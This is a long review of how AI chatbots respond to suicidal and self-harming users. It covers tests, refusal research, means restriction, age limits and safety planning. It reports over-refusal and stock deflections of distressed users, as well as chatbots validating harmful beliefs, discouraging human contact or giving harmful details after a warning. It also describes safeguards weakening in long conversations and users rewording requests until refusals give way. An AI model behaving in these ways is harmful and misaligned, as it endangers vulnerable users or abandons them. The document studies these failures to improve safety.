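Training affects every product built on the model. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for appropriate answers. Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate partly from people's preferences and partly from its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. The second source matters because people often approve of replies that mislead them, as the ratings of disempowering conversations showed.

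Instructions are quicker to change. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the system prompt (Claude's standing instructions) on claude.ai had largely dealt with this and other problems. But another company that builds a chatbot on one of these models has to write its own instructions, and may not know that the model needs them.

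General instructions to act more like a therapist are also unreliable. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that were the same except for such a prompt. The prompt improved the risk score in 24 pairs and worsened it in 37, and the average change was 0.11 points. A small IBM model gained almost 18 points while an NVIDIA model lost about 6, so a company can't assume that a prompt that helped one model will help another.

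#### Sending the conversation to a reasoning model

Routing means software chooses which model answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking in September 2025. These models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI said that GPT-5-thinking applied safety guidelines more consistently.

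Test results OpenAI published that November suggest that routing was a good idea at first but soon became questionable for some users. The table shows the share of replies to difficult prompts that followed OpenAI's rules. "Instant" is the faster model that ChatGPT used by default, before and after an update in October 2025.

| Subject | GPT-5-thinking | Instant, August | Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
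| Self-harm, intent | 95.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 97.9% | 85.8% | 94.3% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 46.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 68.8% | 98.6% |

When routing began, the reasoning model did better than the default model in all four rows. A month later, it was still better on self-harm but much worse on delusions and reliance. Sending every distressed user to GPT-5-thinking at that point would have made replies safer for some people and less safe for others. A company therefore has to recheck its routing whenever it updates either model, and the router has to identify the kind of distress as well as its severity.

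A model won't necessarily handle a crisis better if it reasons for longer. Vowels and colleagues compared 30 pairs of configurations that differed only in how much reasoning the model did. More reasoning raised the risk score in 9 pairs and lowered it in 21. On average, the score fell by about 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Routing is still an option, because a company can choose a model that has done better in tests.

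### What the 2025 tests found

Companies have replaced most of the models tested in 2025, so their scores are mainly useful as history. The scores also show how much a result depends on how a company measures it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the default model on deliberately difficult prompts. Another model graded the replies. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. It rose less for self-harm, from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

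The improvement on self-harm intent did not appear in the results OpenAI published in November 2025, in which both versions scored 89.3%. OpenAI had warned that its tests might change. On another measure, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related replies that followed OpenAI's guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. Depending on the test, the same update raised scores by 14 points, 6 points or not at all. It probably helped, but none of these figures is a precise estimate of how much.

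OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate 677 replies from challenging mental health conversations. It reports that they found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The automated grader's figures compare the update with the previous GPT-5, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that people would notice a difference, but a 39% reduction still leaves most of the undesirable replies.

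Anthropic's tests show that a model can do almost perfectly on single messages and still fail in conversations. Anthropic ran the tests without Claude's system prompt to see how the model itself tends to behave.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
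| Recovery in the middle of a conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the recovery test, Anthropic used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of them poor, and the new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written them. This is harder than responding well from the start, because a model tends to stay consistent with replies it appears to have written. Opus 4.1 scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.5 on single messages but 55 points below it on the recovery test. Testing only single messages would have made the two models look about equally safe.

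*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) also tested single messages, but many more of them. Five models answered about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets, and each model answered every message three times. Few replies were harmful overall, from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast, but 60% of the messages involved no crisis. When messages were about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful, compared with 4.8% of Llama 4 Scout's and 2.9% of GPT-4o mini's.

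Some of the worst replies began with a short warning and then gave the harmful information. A system that checked only for a warning or a helpline number could have counted them as safe. GPT-4o mini often gave a formulaic reply instead, saying it was sorry but couldn't provide the help people needed, and suggesting a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages received a middling score, often for this reason. All five models struggled when people asked for information without saying why they wanted it.

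### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and that its classifiers had failed to block some content because they underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and adjusting the thresholds for blocking.

Anthropic's explanation of its recovery test suggests that the problem arises partly because each reply becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next one. If the model has spent an hour playing a sympathetic friend who never objects, an objection no longer fits the pattern. A user can also set the pattern on purpose, as Rottenberg did with the prompt for Harry.

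Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's replies didn't get worse as the conversation went on, because the model has more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 98.6% chance of being appropriate, the chance that 20 in a row were appropriate would be about 75% (0.986²⁰). OpenAI has described a decline in long conversations, but a company that sees more failures in them can't assume that the decline explains all of those failures.

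OpenAI has since reported progress, including the gains in long conversations from its May 2026 update. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on tests in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations, much like the safety summaries. The company says Astra also adds fewer unnecessary caveats when answering harmless requests, so the gains don't seem to come simply from more caution.

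Outside researchers have tested only conversations much shorter than the ones that caused concern. Bentley's and Vowels's simulated conversations stopped at 20 turns, while Rottenberg's log filled nearly 1,800 pages. Vowels and colleagues found that 20 turns were sometimes too few for a model to ask about several risks and then make a safety plan.

### What the 2026 tests found

The best models of 2026 respond well to most simulated crises. In K-Bench, scores for handling risk ranged from 52.4 to 96.1, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Severity made little difference to overall scores, which averaged 96.8 when the danger was low and 96.4 when it was imminent. However, 84 of the 125 configurations did worse in the imminent cases.

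Newer models are not always safer, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved its responses in both cases. These results cover harmful requests of all kinds, so they don't show whether responses to suicidal users became worse.

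Chatbots differ much more between products than between versions. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* reports on 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, that researchers ran with publicly available chatbots in mid-2026. A language model played six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide in half the conversations and planning it in the other half. Another model counted the chatbots' harmful behaviors, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact.

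The researchers called a conversation high-intensity if the chatbot showed at least five harmful behaviors. This applied to 10% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 17% with GPT-5.5 and 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but to 77% with the companion app Replika and 85% to 93% with three Character.AI characters. The rate for Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, was 83%. Even Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of its conversations.

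The chatbots responded differently at the most dangerous stage of a crisis, when the character had a plan. GPT-5.5 became safer, with its high-intensity share falling from 23% to 10%. Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%, and the average number of harmful behaviors per conversation on Replika tripled from 6 to 18.

Grok recognized that the user was at risk in 85% of conversations but still replied badly in most of them. Better detection would not have fixed those replies, because Grok had already recognized the risk.

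### Simulated patients and automated graders

Almost all of these tests use language models to play the users, grade the replies, or both. It would be unethical to put suicidal people in front of a chatbot that might fail, and clinicians can't read every conversation each time a company updates a model. The tests' reliability depends on how closely the models match the real users and clinicians they replace.

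Automated graders agree with clinicians fairly well. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view. In K-Bench, the grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, and pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. A consensus leaves out individual clinicians' odd decisions, so it is easier to agree with than another individual is. The graders' higher scores therefore don't mean that they have better judgment than clinicians.

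A grader can also agree with clinicians often on average and still miss the most serious errors. When most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the four graders that Bentley and colleagues tried agreed with them in only 77% to 85% of cases. A company that relied on one of these graders would miss roughly one dangerous failing in five. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, so some cases may have no clear answer for a grader to match.

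The companion-app study's labels are less well validated. Its six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful and protective behavior but did not check the grader's labels against actual conversations. The grader was also an OpenAI model, so it might favor the style of OpenAI's chatbots. Such a bias would not easily explain the wide gap between the safest and most harmful products, but smaller differences in the rankings are less certain.

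Simulated users are less convincing than automated graders. Clinicians in Bentley's study rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic and noticed that they repeated themselves. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. A test meant to include guarded users, who are the hardest to help, may therefore be full of simulated users who openly say what is troubling them.

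Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations between people and a voice AI called Amanda, and found that the language overlapped substantially. But those conversations came from studies that excluded anyone who showed signs of risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism of the simulated patients who weren't in danger, but is little evidence of how realistic the suicidal ones were.

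A simulated patient also has no life outside the test. These tests can show whether a chatbot asked about suicide, but not whether a real person would have answered honestly, closed the app, called someone or felt rejected for a week afterward.

### Is a quick referral a form of abandonment?

Many chatbots have responded to suicidal messages with a refusal and a helpline number. Kaveladze and colleagues call this avoidance and argue that it protects companies from liability but harms users. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets a stock message may conclude that telling someone was a mistake. People who can't afford care, or who have had bad experiences with a helpline, may have no other source of help.

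They would let people keep talking with the chatbot when it seems to be the best help available, but it should explain that trained humans are more reliable. It should still recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. They also want governments to shield companies from some liability if they follow agreed guidelines. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and could benefit from such a rule. Their article is an argument about design and offers no evidence that people who keep talking to a chatbot come to less harm.

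Whiteside fears that a chatbot that keeps talking will become a substitute for human help. In her interview with Psychiatric Times, she says chatbots should act "less like 'therapists' and more like bridges." If a user tries to set up a therapist like Harry, she would have the chatbot decline the role, state that it is a machine and help the user think of someone to talk to. Rottenberg's case supports this concern. ChatGPT kept talking with Rottenberg after her disclosure, and months passed without anyone else finding out.

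Whiteside would also have the chatbot repeat that it is a machine every time someone mentions suicidal thoughts, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders may do the most harm in emotional conversations. A chatbot could state its limits once and give a reason that helps the user act, such as that it can't come over or check on them later.

Kaveladze and colleagues agree with Whiteside more than their language suggests. Both want the chatbot to assess how serious the danger is, respond warmly and help the user reach a person. Kaveladze and colleagues also warn against emotional over-reliance on the chatbot, and Whiteside would have it share calming steps while the user is on the phone with 988. They mainly disagree about what to do when a user refuses every referral. Kaveladze and colleagues would have the chatbot keep supporting the user, while Whiteside would have it keep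 redirecting them.

Changing a chatbot's replies during a crisis is harder in companion apps. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. If it suddenly starts talking like a crisis worker, the user may feel that the friend has vanished, but the alien character is poorly suited to handling a suicidal crisis. Companies could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how a character will step out of its role and telling users about the plan before they become attached.

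The answer to this dispute should depend on whether continued conversation brings people closer to human help or replaces it. The Koko trial offers some support for the idea that it brings them closer, because more users reported contacting a crisis service when the app explored their objections than when it only listed the services. But those users received a few short prompts, while a chatbot conversation can last all night. A better test would randomly assign distressed users to a brief referral or to continued support with repeated offers of a referral, then check a day later whether they had reached anyone for help.

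## Withholding harmful information and setting limits by default

Means restriction makes the means of self-harm harder to reach, whatever a person decides in the moment. A barrier on a bridge protects someone who hasn't noticed they are in danger and would never call a helpline, and it works without anyone detecting the crisis. Means restriction is therefore the clearest test of what a safeguard can achieve without relying on the person it protects.

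### Barriers at known sites

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Shin et al., 2025) pooled before-and-after studies of places where many people had died by suicide, most of them bridges. The table shows the changes where restricting physical access was the only measure.

| Suicides | Change | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| At the site itself | −91% | −96% to −79% |
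| At nearby sites of the same type | −1% | −28% to +38% |
| At more distant sites of the same type | −1% | −24% to +29% |
| At sites of another or unspecified type | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| By the same method, anywhere in the area | −23% | −35% to −8% |
| By other methods | +4% | −10% to +22% |
| All suicides | −3% | −17% to +14% |

Most people who would have died at these sites apparently did not go to a similar place instead. The 19% rise at other kinds of site could be due to chance, but the data can't rule out that some people went elsewhere.

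The change in total suicides is too small to distinguish from no change. This limits the evidence but is not surprising. In an Australian study that Too and colleagues cite, such places accounted for about 1% of all suicides, so even a perfect barrier would barely change the total.

Researchers used to have more reason to worry about displacement. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which suicides fell by 86% at the protected sites but rose by 44% at nearby ones, for a net reduction of 28%. The evidence for that rise came largely from studies with few deaths. One of the larger studies first reported a 63% increase at nearby bridges, but with more years of data, the change was a 20% decrease. Its researchers thought media reports about bridge suicides had probably caused the temporary rise.

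The evidence is also narrower than the number of publications suggests. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, found ten systematic reviews of barriers, but these drew on only 22 original studies, so they agree partly because they count the same few sites. Data from new sites is therefore valuable. San Francisco finished a net along the full length of the Golden Gate Bridge in early 2024, and the Golden Gate Bridge District's *89 Years of Innovation at the Golden Gate Bridge* (2026) reports that suicides there declined by 73% that year and by 87% in 2025.

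### Smaller packs and outright bans

A limit can save lives even if it doesn't make the harmful act impossible. In 1998 the UK restricted the amount of a common painkiller that shops could sell in one pack. In *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation*, Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013) compared deaths in England and Wales over the next 11 years with the number predicted from earlier trends. They found 765 fewer deaths than predicted, a 43% reduction. A more cautious calculation, which assumed that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, gave a 36% reduction.

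Non-fatal overdoses did not fall at the one hospital where the researchers tracked them, averaging 567 a year before the law and 602 afterward. If that hospital was typical, people in crisis kept taking overdoses but were less likely to die. This may be because the law reduced how much medicine people were likely to have at home. In earlier interviews, many patients had described overdosing impulsively on medicine that was already in the house.

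Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the decline. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size … Reduce Suicides?*, discuss a rival analysis in which researchers found little evidence that the new rules caused a fall in deaths from an average of 212 a year to 154. Deaths from other drugs were falling too, by 25% in Gunnell's data, and studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. The sudden drop in Gunnell's results disappeared when the analysis started nine months earlier, when manufacturers began changing their packs, although the downward trend remained. But adjusting for deaths from other drugs hardly changed the estimate. The law probably reduced deaths, but the 43% figure may overstate its effect.

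Bans on highly hazardous pesticides have had the largest effects on total suicides. Steeg and colleagues report that overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45% in the better studies. Some people switched methods. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that another method became more common after restrictions there, but the increase was small compared with the fall in poisonings, and total suicides dropped markedly. Switching was more common after countries made household gas less toxic, with suicides by other methods rising in eight of 13. The net benefit depends on how many people switch and how deadly the method they switch to is.

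### Refusing the information, not the person

A chatbot can withhold details that would make self-harm easier or more dangerous. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively instead. Separate classifiers block replies that break this rule, with stronger protection for minors and for people who aren't logged in.

Companies used to train models mainly to decide whether a request was harmful, then either answer it or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a worried parent or from someone in danger. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which judges the answer rather than the intention behind the question. The model first learns from examples to reason about a written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe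 ones, more heavily when the harm is more serious. It can also reward indirect help, such as suggesting a safer option.

If someone asks whether a medicine is dangerous, the chatbot can say that it is, that anyone who may have taken too much needs urgent medical care even if they feel well, and that the medicine should be locked away. It can leave out quantities. This gives a parent what they need without giving a person in crisis anything that increases the danger. Because the chatbot withholds the same details from everyone, the protection doesn't depend on users admitting why they asked. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer on such ambiguous requests than the earlier model o3, and its remaining failures were less severe.

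Withholding harmful information becomes a problem when the model also refuses to engage with the person. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The posts described distress and did not ask for instructions. Even so, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini refused, deflected or gave a generic non-answer to between 21% and 28% of posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 10% to 19%, while most of the others rarely refused.

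When Llama received labels describing the suicidal themes in Reddit posts, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of replies with at least one fault, such as overlooked distress or inaccurate information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Clinicians helped write a protocol for acknowledging a person's disclosure, checking their immediate safety and helping them find support. Models given this protocol produced significantly fewer faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less.

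Another language model graded the replies, and a protocol that describes good behavior will raise scores on a checklist of good behavior. The models also saw only single posts. But the result makes sense, since a model that has learned only what to avoid still has to produce some reply.

A blunt refusal may also hurt the user. Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* felt that support was suddenly withdrawn when a chatbot refused and its attentive tone turned impersonal, and some thought they had done something wrong. A mental health professional in the study expected a hopeless person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this abrupt refusal secondary harm and argues that it could leave people isolated when they are most distressed. That is plausible, but interviews and arguments can't show how often it happens or whether it leads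 to physical harm.

### Judging a request by what came before

Much of what a person in crisis might ask for is ordinary information that no company could reasonably withhold from everyone, so the chatbot has to judge the request in light of what the user said earlier. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this within a conversation and uses safety summaries to carry warning signs into later ones. When the context is alarming enough, ChatGPT should withhold the details, try to calm the situation and guide the user toward support.

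This gives up the main advantage of a barrier, because protection now depends on detection. Models are often poor at connecting small signs. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios around one everyday conversation of 21 user messages. In each scenario, the user mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing, either all in the last message or one at a time during the conversation. The support workers decided how strong a response each case needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

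| Replies that met the support workers' standard | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers' own expectations hardly changed when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 scored 3% against their demanding standard, but it still suggested some form of support in 71% of the same conversations. Peart and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off and without system prompts, memory or safety classifiers, so finished products may do better.

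These tests ran in June and July 2026, after OpenAI had reported large gains at recognizing risk that builds up over time. Both results can be true, because OpenAI worked on acute danger, whereas Peart's users never mentioned a plan to end their lives. The study also measured expressions of concern rather than withheld information. Still, if five worrying remarks don't lead a model to ask how someone is, they probably won't change what information it gives that person.

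### Where the comparison with barriers breaks down

Withholding information may still help even when people can find it elsewhere. People could also have gone to another bridge, and most apparently didn't. Reaching another bridge takes much more time and effort than a web search, so the pack-size law is a closer comparison, since anyone could go to a second shop. If that law did save lives, then even a modest obstacle can matter in a crisis that may last only minutes. A chatbot can also fit its answer to the user's situation and respond to follow-up questions, so a web page doesn't fully replace what it withholds.

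Withholding information also leaves the means available. Many of the overdose patients had used what was already at home. A refusal does not help someone who has the means within reach and believes they know enough, so it probably protects a smaller share of people than a barrier at a site does.

The more serious difference is that a user may be able to persuade a chatbot to drop a limit, which is impossible with a barrier. The user can reword a request, give another reason for it or keep going, and ChatGPT's safeguards have sometimes weakened in long conversations. Protection also varies greatly by product. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's test, GPT-5 nano gave harmful replies to 1.2% of messages about self-harm, a far lower rate than Grok 4 Fast's.

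Steeg and colleagues cite evidence that full barriers prevent more suicides than partial ones. A chatbot that refuses a request four times and complies on the fifth resembles a partial barrier. Repeated requests should be less likely to get past software that checks the finished reply than past the model that has been talking with the user for hours, as long as the software judges the reply's content without considering the reasons the user gave.

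Studies of refusals measure text, so there is no equivalent of the 91% figure for chatbots. Withholding dangerous details is still a sensible default, because it inconveniences most users very little and could matter a great deal to a few. But companies shouldn't expect it to work as well as a barrier.

### Defaults for minors

Some defaults restrict who may use a product. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personas, announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. The company also promised them other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from November 25.

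The case for the ban is fairly strong. In the mid-2026 tests of companion apps, conversations with Character.AI's characters were among the most harmful, and the ban can keep teenagers from starting them without a classifier or a person having to detect a crisis. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the move, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages and whether the ban would address wider harms from chatbots. Some teenagers will presumably claim to be older or move to an app with fewer protections. Others had less than four weeks to part from a character they may have talked to every day for months.

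OpenAI has kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gives them a more protected version. It began rolling out age prediction on consumer plans in January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a prediction can change, so an adult's account may move to the teen version after months of normal use. OpenAI then emails the adult, prompts them to verify their age, and removes the teen protections once they do.

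An adult whom an age-estimation system treats as a teenager will probably notice and has a reason to complain, but a teenager whom it treats as an adult may not notice, or may be pleased. A company that relies on complaints to find mistakes will therefore hear mostly about adults treated as teenagers, the less dangerous error. This is a reason to apply the teen version when the estimate is uncertain, although more adults will then have to prove their age or accept restrictions they don't need.

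### Voluntary and compulsory time limits

Character.AI's two-hour limit was compulsory, but a ChatGPT user can dismiss a break reminder with one tap. Gambling has both voluntary and compulsory limits. Many betting sites let customers cap their own deposits, while Norway's state gambling company also sets the most any customer can lose in a month. Voluntary caps mostly reach people who already suspect they have a problem, while compulsory caps also cover people who don't, though they may send the heaviest users to a competitor.

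Research on means restriction offers some support for firm rules. One review summarized by Steeg and colleagues concluded that banning dangerous pesticides worked better than requiring a license to use them. But pesticide bans and gambling limits block something harmful each time they take effect, while a time limit on a chatbot stops any conversation, whether the user is arguing with an imaginary friend or talking honestly for the first time in weeks.

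Time limits suit gradual overreliance better than acute distress. A two-hour cap would rarely affect teenagers on ChatGPT, most of whom use it far less than that, and someone who opens the app during a brief crisis won't reach the cap either. It could also cut off a heavy user in the middle of a crisis.

### When a limit cuts someone off

Suppose a student has been chatting since ten in the evening and, shortly before midnight, writes that they have been thinking about suicide. The chatbot asks whether anyone else is at home, and the student types "my roommate". A notice then appears that the student has reached today's limit, which blocks the chatbot's next message, a suggestion to wake the roommate. A cap on free messages, a paywall or a company's decision to close the conversation would have the same effect.

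If a refusal can feel like rejection, a locked screen at that point may feel worse. Many people in Ajmani's survey turned to AI in a crisis because they couldn't reach a professional, so they may have had nobody else to write to.

Providers can waive limits for users who seem to be at risk. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in 2025, it told them not to use it if a user might be in imminent danger of harming themselves or someone else. The same exception could apply to message caps and paywalls, since a few more free replies would cost a company very little.

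However, an exemption works only if the software recognizes the danger. Sword Health's system never flagged 8% of the risky conversations in its test. If 1,000 people in similar conversations reached a cap with an exemption based on that system, the cap would still cut off about 80 of them. Building some protection into the limit for everyone would be safer. The chatbot could warn users several messages ahead, and the final screen could include a button to call a crisis line and a way to continue briefly if the user is not safe. This would still rely partly on the user, but it would help people the classifier missed.

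If the chatbot allows unlimited time past the session limit, a lonely user might learn that mentioning suicide keeps the conversation open, and someone in real danger might stay with the chatbot all night instead of waking a roommate. The chatbot should use the extra messages to find out how urgent the danger is and help the user reach another person. If the user still can't or won't contact anyone, the chatbot should stay available and keep trying, because closing the conversation on schedule would leave them alone.

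## Decisions the user makes in advance

In precommitment, a person decides while calm what should happen in a later crisis. This relies on the person's own judgment, whereas a default limit applies a company's judgment to everyone. Someone who can't bring themselves to ask for help during a crisis may find it easy to say beforehand whom they would want to hear from.

The choice still has to take effect later, and the common forms differ in who has to make that happen.

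| Decision made in advance | Who puts it into effect in the crisis | Can the person back out then? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The person, by remembering and following it | Yes, by ignoring it |
| If-then plan | The person, ideally without much thought | Yes |
| Psychiatric advance directive or joint crisis plan | Clinicians | It depends on the country's law |
| Trusted Contact in ChatGPT | OpenAI's software and staff, then the contact | Yes, in the settings |

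A safety plan that stays in a drawer is therefore still a user-dependent safeguard, although it leaves the user with fewer decisions to make.

### Safety plans

 

*Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide* describes the most widely accepted kind of safety plan, the Safety Planning Intervention, which a clinician and a patient write together. It has six steps for the patient to follow in order when feeling suicidal: recognize early warning signs, try to cope alone, seek distraction in company or a change of place, turn to supportive people, contact crisis services, and restrict access to lethal means. The patient can stop at whichever step makes them feel better. Restricting access can also happen well before a crisis, and it then works without the patient having to remember anything, like a barrier on a bridge.

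In *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, a pilot trial, the clinician and participant first discussed the participant's most recent suicidal crisis. The clinician then used a "suicide risk curve" to explain why a safety plan would help, and after that they filled in the steps together.

Safety plans have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised a clinician not to attempt suicide and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, an article on discharge from psychiatric hospitals, reports no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behavior. It also warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. A contract is also a precommitment, but it doesn't give the patient steps to follow when the urge returns. A chatbot that asks a user to promise to stay safe tonight would repeat this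 mistake.

#### Do they reduce suicidal behavior?

Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues published the best-known study in 2018. They followed 1,640 emergency department patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Some patients received a safety plan and structured follow-up phone calls, while others received usual care. According to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, suicidal behavior over six months was about 45% less common among patients who received the plan and calls, and they were about twice as likely to go to an outpatient mental health appointment. Suicidal behavior occurred in 3.0% of these patients and 5.3% of the others, so about 44 patients had to receive the plan and calls for one fewer to show suicidal behavior.

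*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this study a randomized trial, but it was quasi-experimental. The researchers compared hospitals that offered the program with hospitals that didn't, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. The design also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the phone calls, which matters for chatbots because a user who fills in a plan online gets no call from a clinician two days later.

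Other studies of adults suggest the same. *Safety Planning for Youth* cites a pooled analysis in which suicide attempts and deaths combined were 43% less common among people who made plans (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). It also describes a randomized trial across eight emergency departments, in which more screening and safety planning cut later suicides and suicide-related health visits by 43%, though the screening may account for some of that reduction. *SAFETEL*, a British pilot trial with 120 patients treated in hospital after a suicide attempt, found that a plan with follow-up calls was feasible and that patients liked its simplicity. The pilot was too small to establish whether the plans prevented further attempts.

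The evidence for young people is thinner. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found ten studies but could pool data from only five. The samples for the main outcomes ranged from 36 to 250 participants, and all five randomized trials had a moderate risk of bias. In one trial of a family crisis program that included a safety plan, 92% of young patients received follow-up care, compared with 76% under usual care, but this doesn't show that the program reduced suicide attempts.

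People also have to be able to carry out the plans they write. Among young emergency patients, those who felt less able to use key parts of a plan, such as calling a hotline, later attempted suicide at a higher rate. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a review of 140 articles, describes a study by Bryan and colleagues in which suicidal thoughts declined more when people used their crisis plans often and remembered them well. Both findings are correlations, and recovering may make it easier to remember a plan and feel confident about it. Still, a company that counts completed plans will learn little about whether people could use them in a crisis.

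### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties a specific situation to a specific response, such as "If I feel trapped, then I will go and sit with my sister." In laboratory research, people who have made such a plan tend to think of the response automatically when the situation arises. If that also happened in a suicidal crisis, following the plan would take much less deliberate thought than choosing from a list of options.

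Researchers have tested deciding in advance with the volitional help sheet. One column lists situations in which people are tempted to harm themselves, and the other lists things they could do instead. The person draws lines linking the situations to the alternatives.

O'Connor, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *A brief psychological intervention to reduce repetition of self-harm*, gave the help sheet to patients at an Edinburgh hospital within 24 hours of a suicide attempt. They randomly assigned 518 patients with a history of self-harm to usual treatment with or without the sheet. Over six months, 26% of the help-sheet group and 28% of the control group returned to hospital after self-harm, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .63).

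A later analysis suggested that the sheet might reduce repeat episodes among people who had completed it and had been in hospital for self-harm before. Among people without that history, it might have increased self-harm, but this result was not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned either comparison and say other studies need to confirm the results.

Eleven of the 259 patients in the help-sheet group never completed the sheet in hospital, usually because they were too tired or upset. The other 96% did, so people can evidently make a plan within a day of a suicide attempt, though they are hardly as calm then as precommitment assumes.

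Two months later, the researchers planned to mail each patient a summary of the responses that patient had chosen. But many patients had drawn so many lines that a short summary would have been confusing, so the researchers mailed blank sheets instead. A plan too complicated to summarize briefly is probably also too complicated to remember in a crisis.

Online versions have done no better. In *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm*, Keyworth, Leather and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,040 British adults who had ever harmed themselves. Half received a help sheet on which they could link any of 13 risky situations to any of 13 responses, and 88% of them made at least one link. The control group filled in a similar sheet about physical activity. Six months later, the help sheet had not significantly reduced self-harm, suicidal thoughts or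 suicide attempts. Some participants had not harmed themselves for more than a year, which left less for the sheet to prevent. A quarter of the sample also missed the follow-up.

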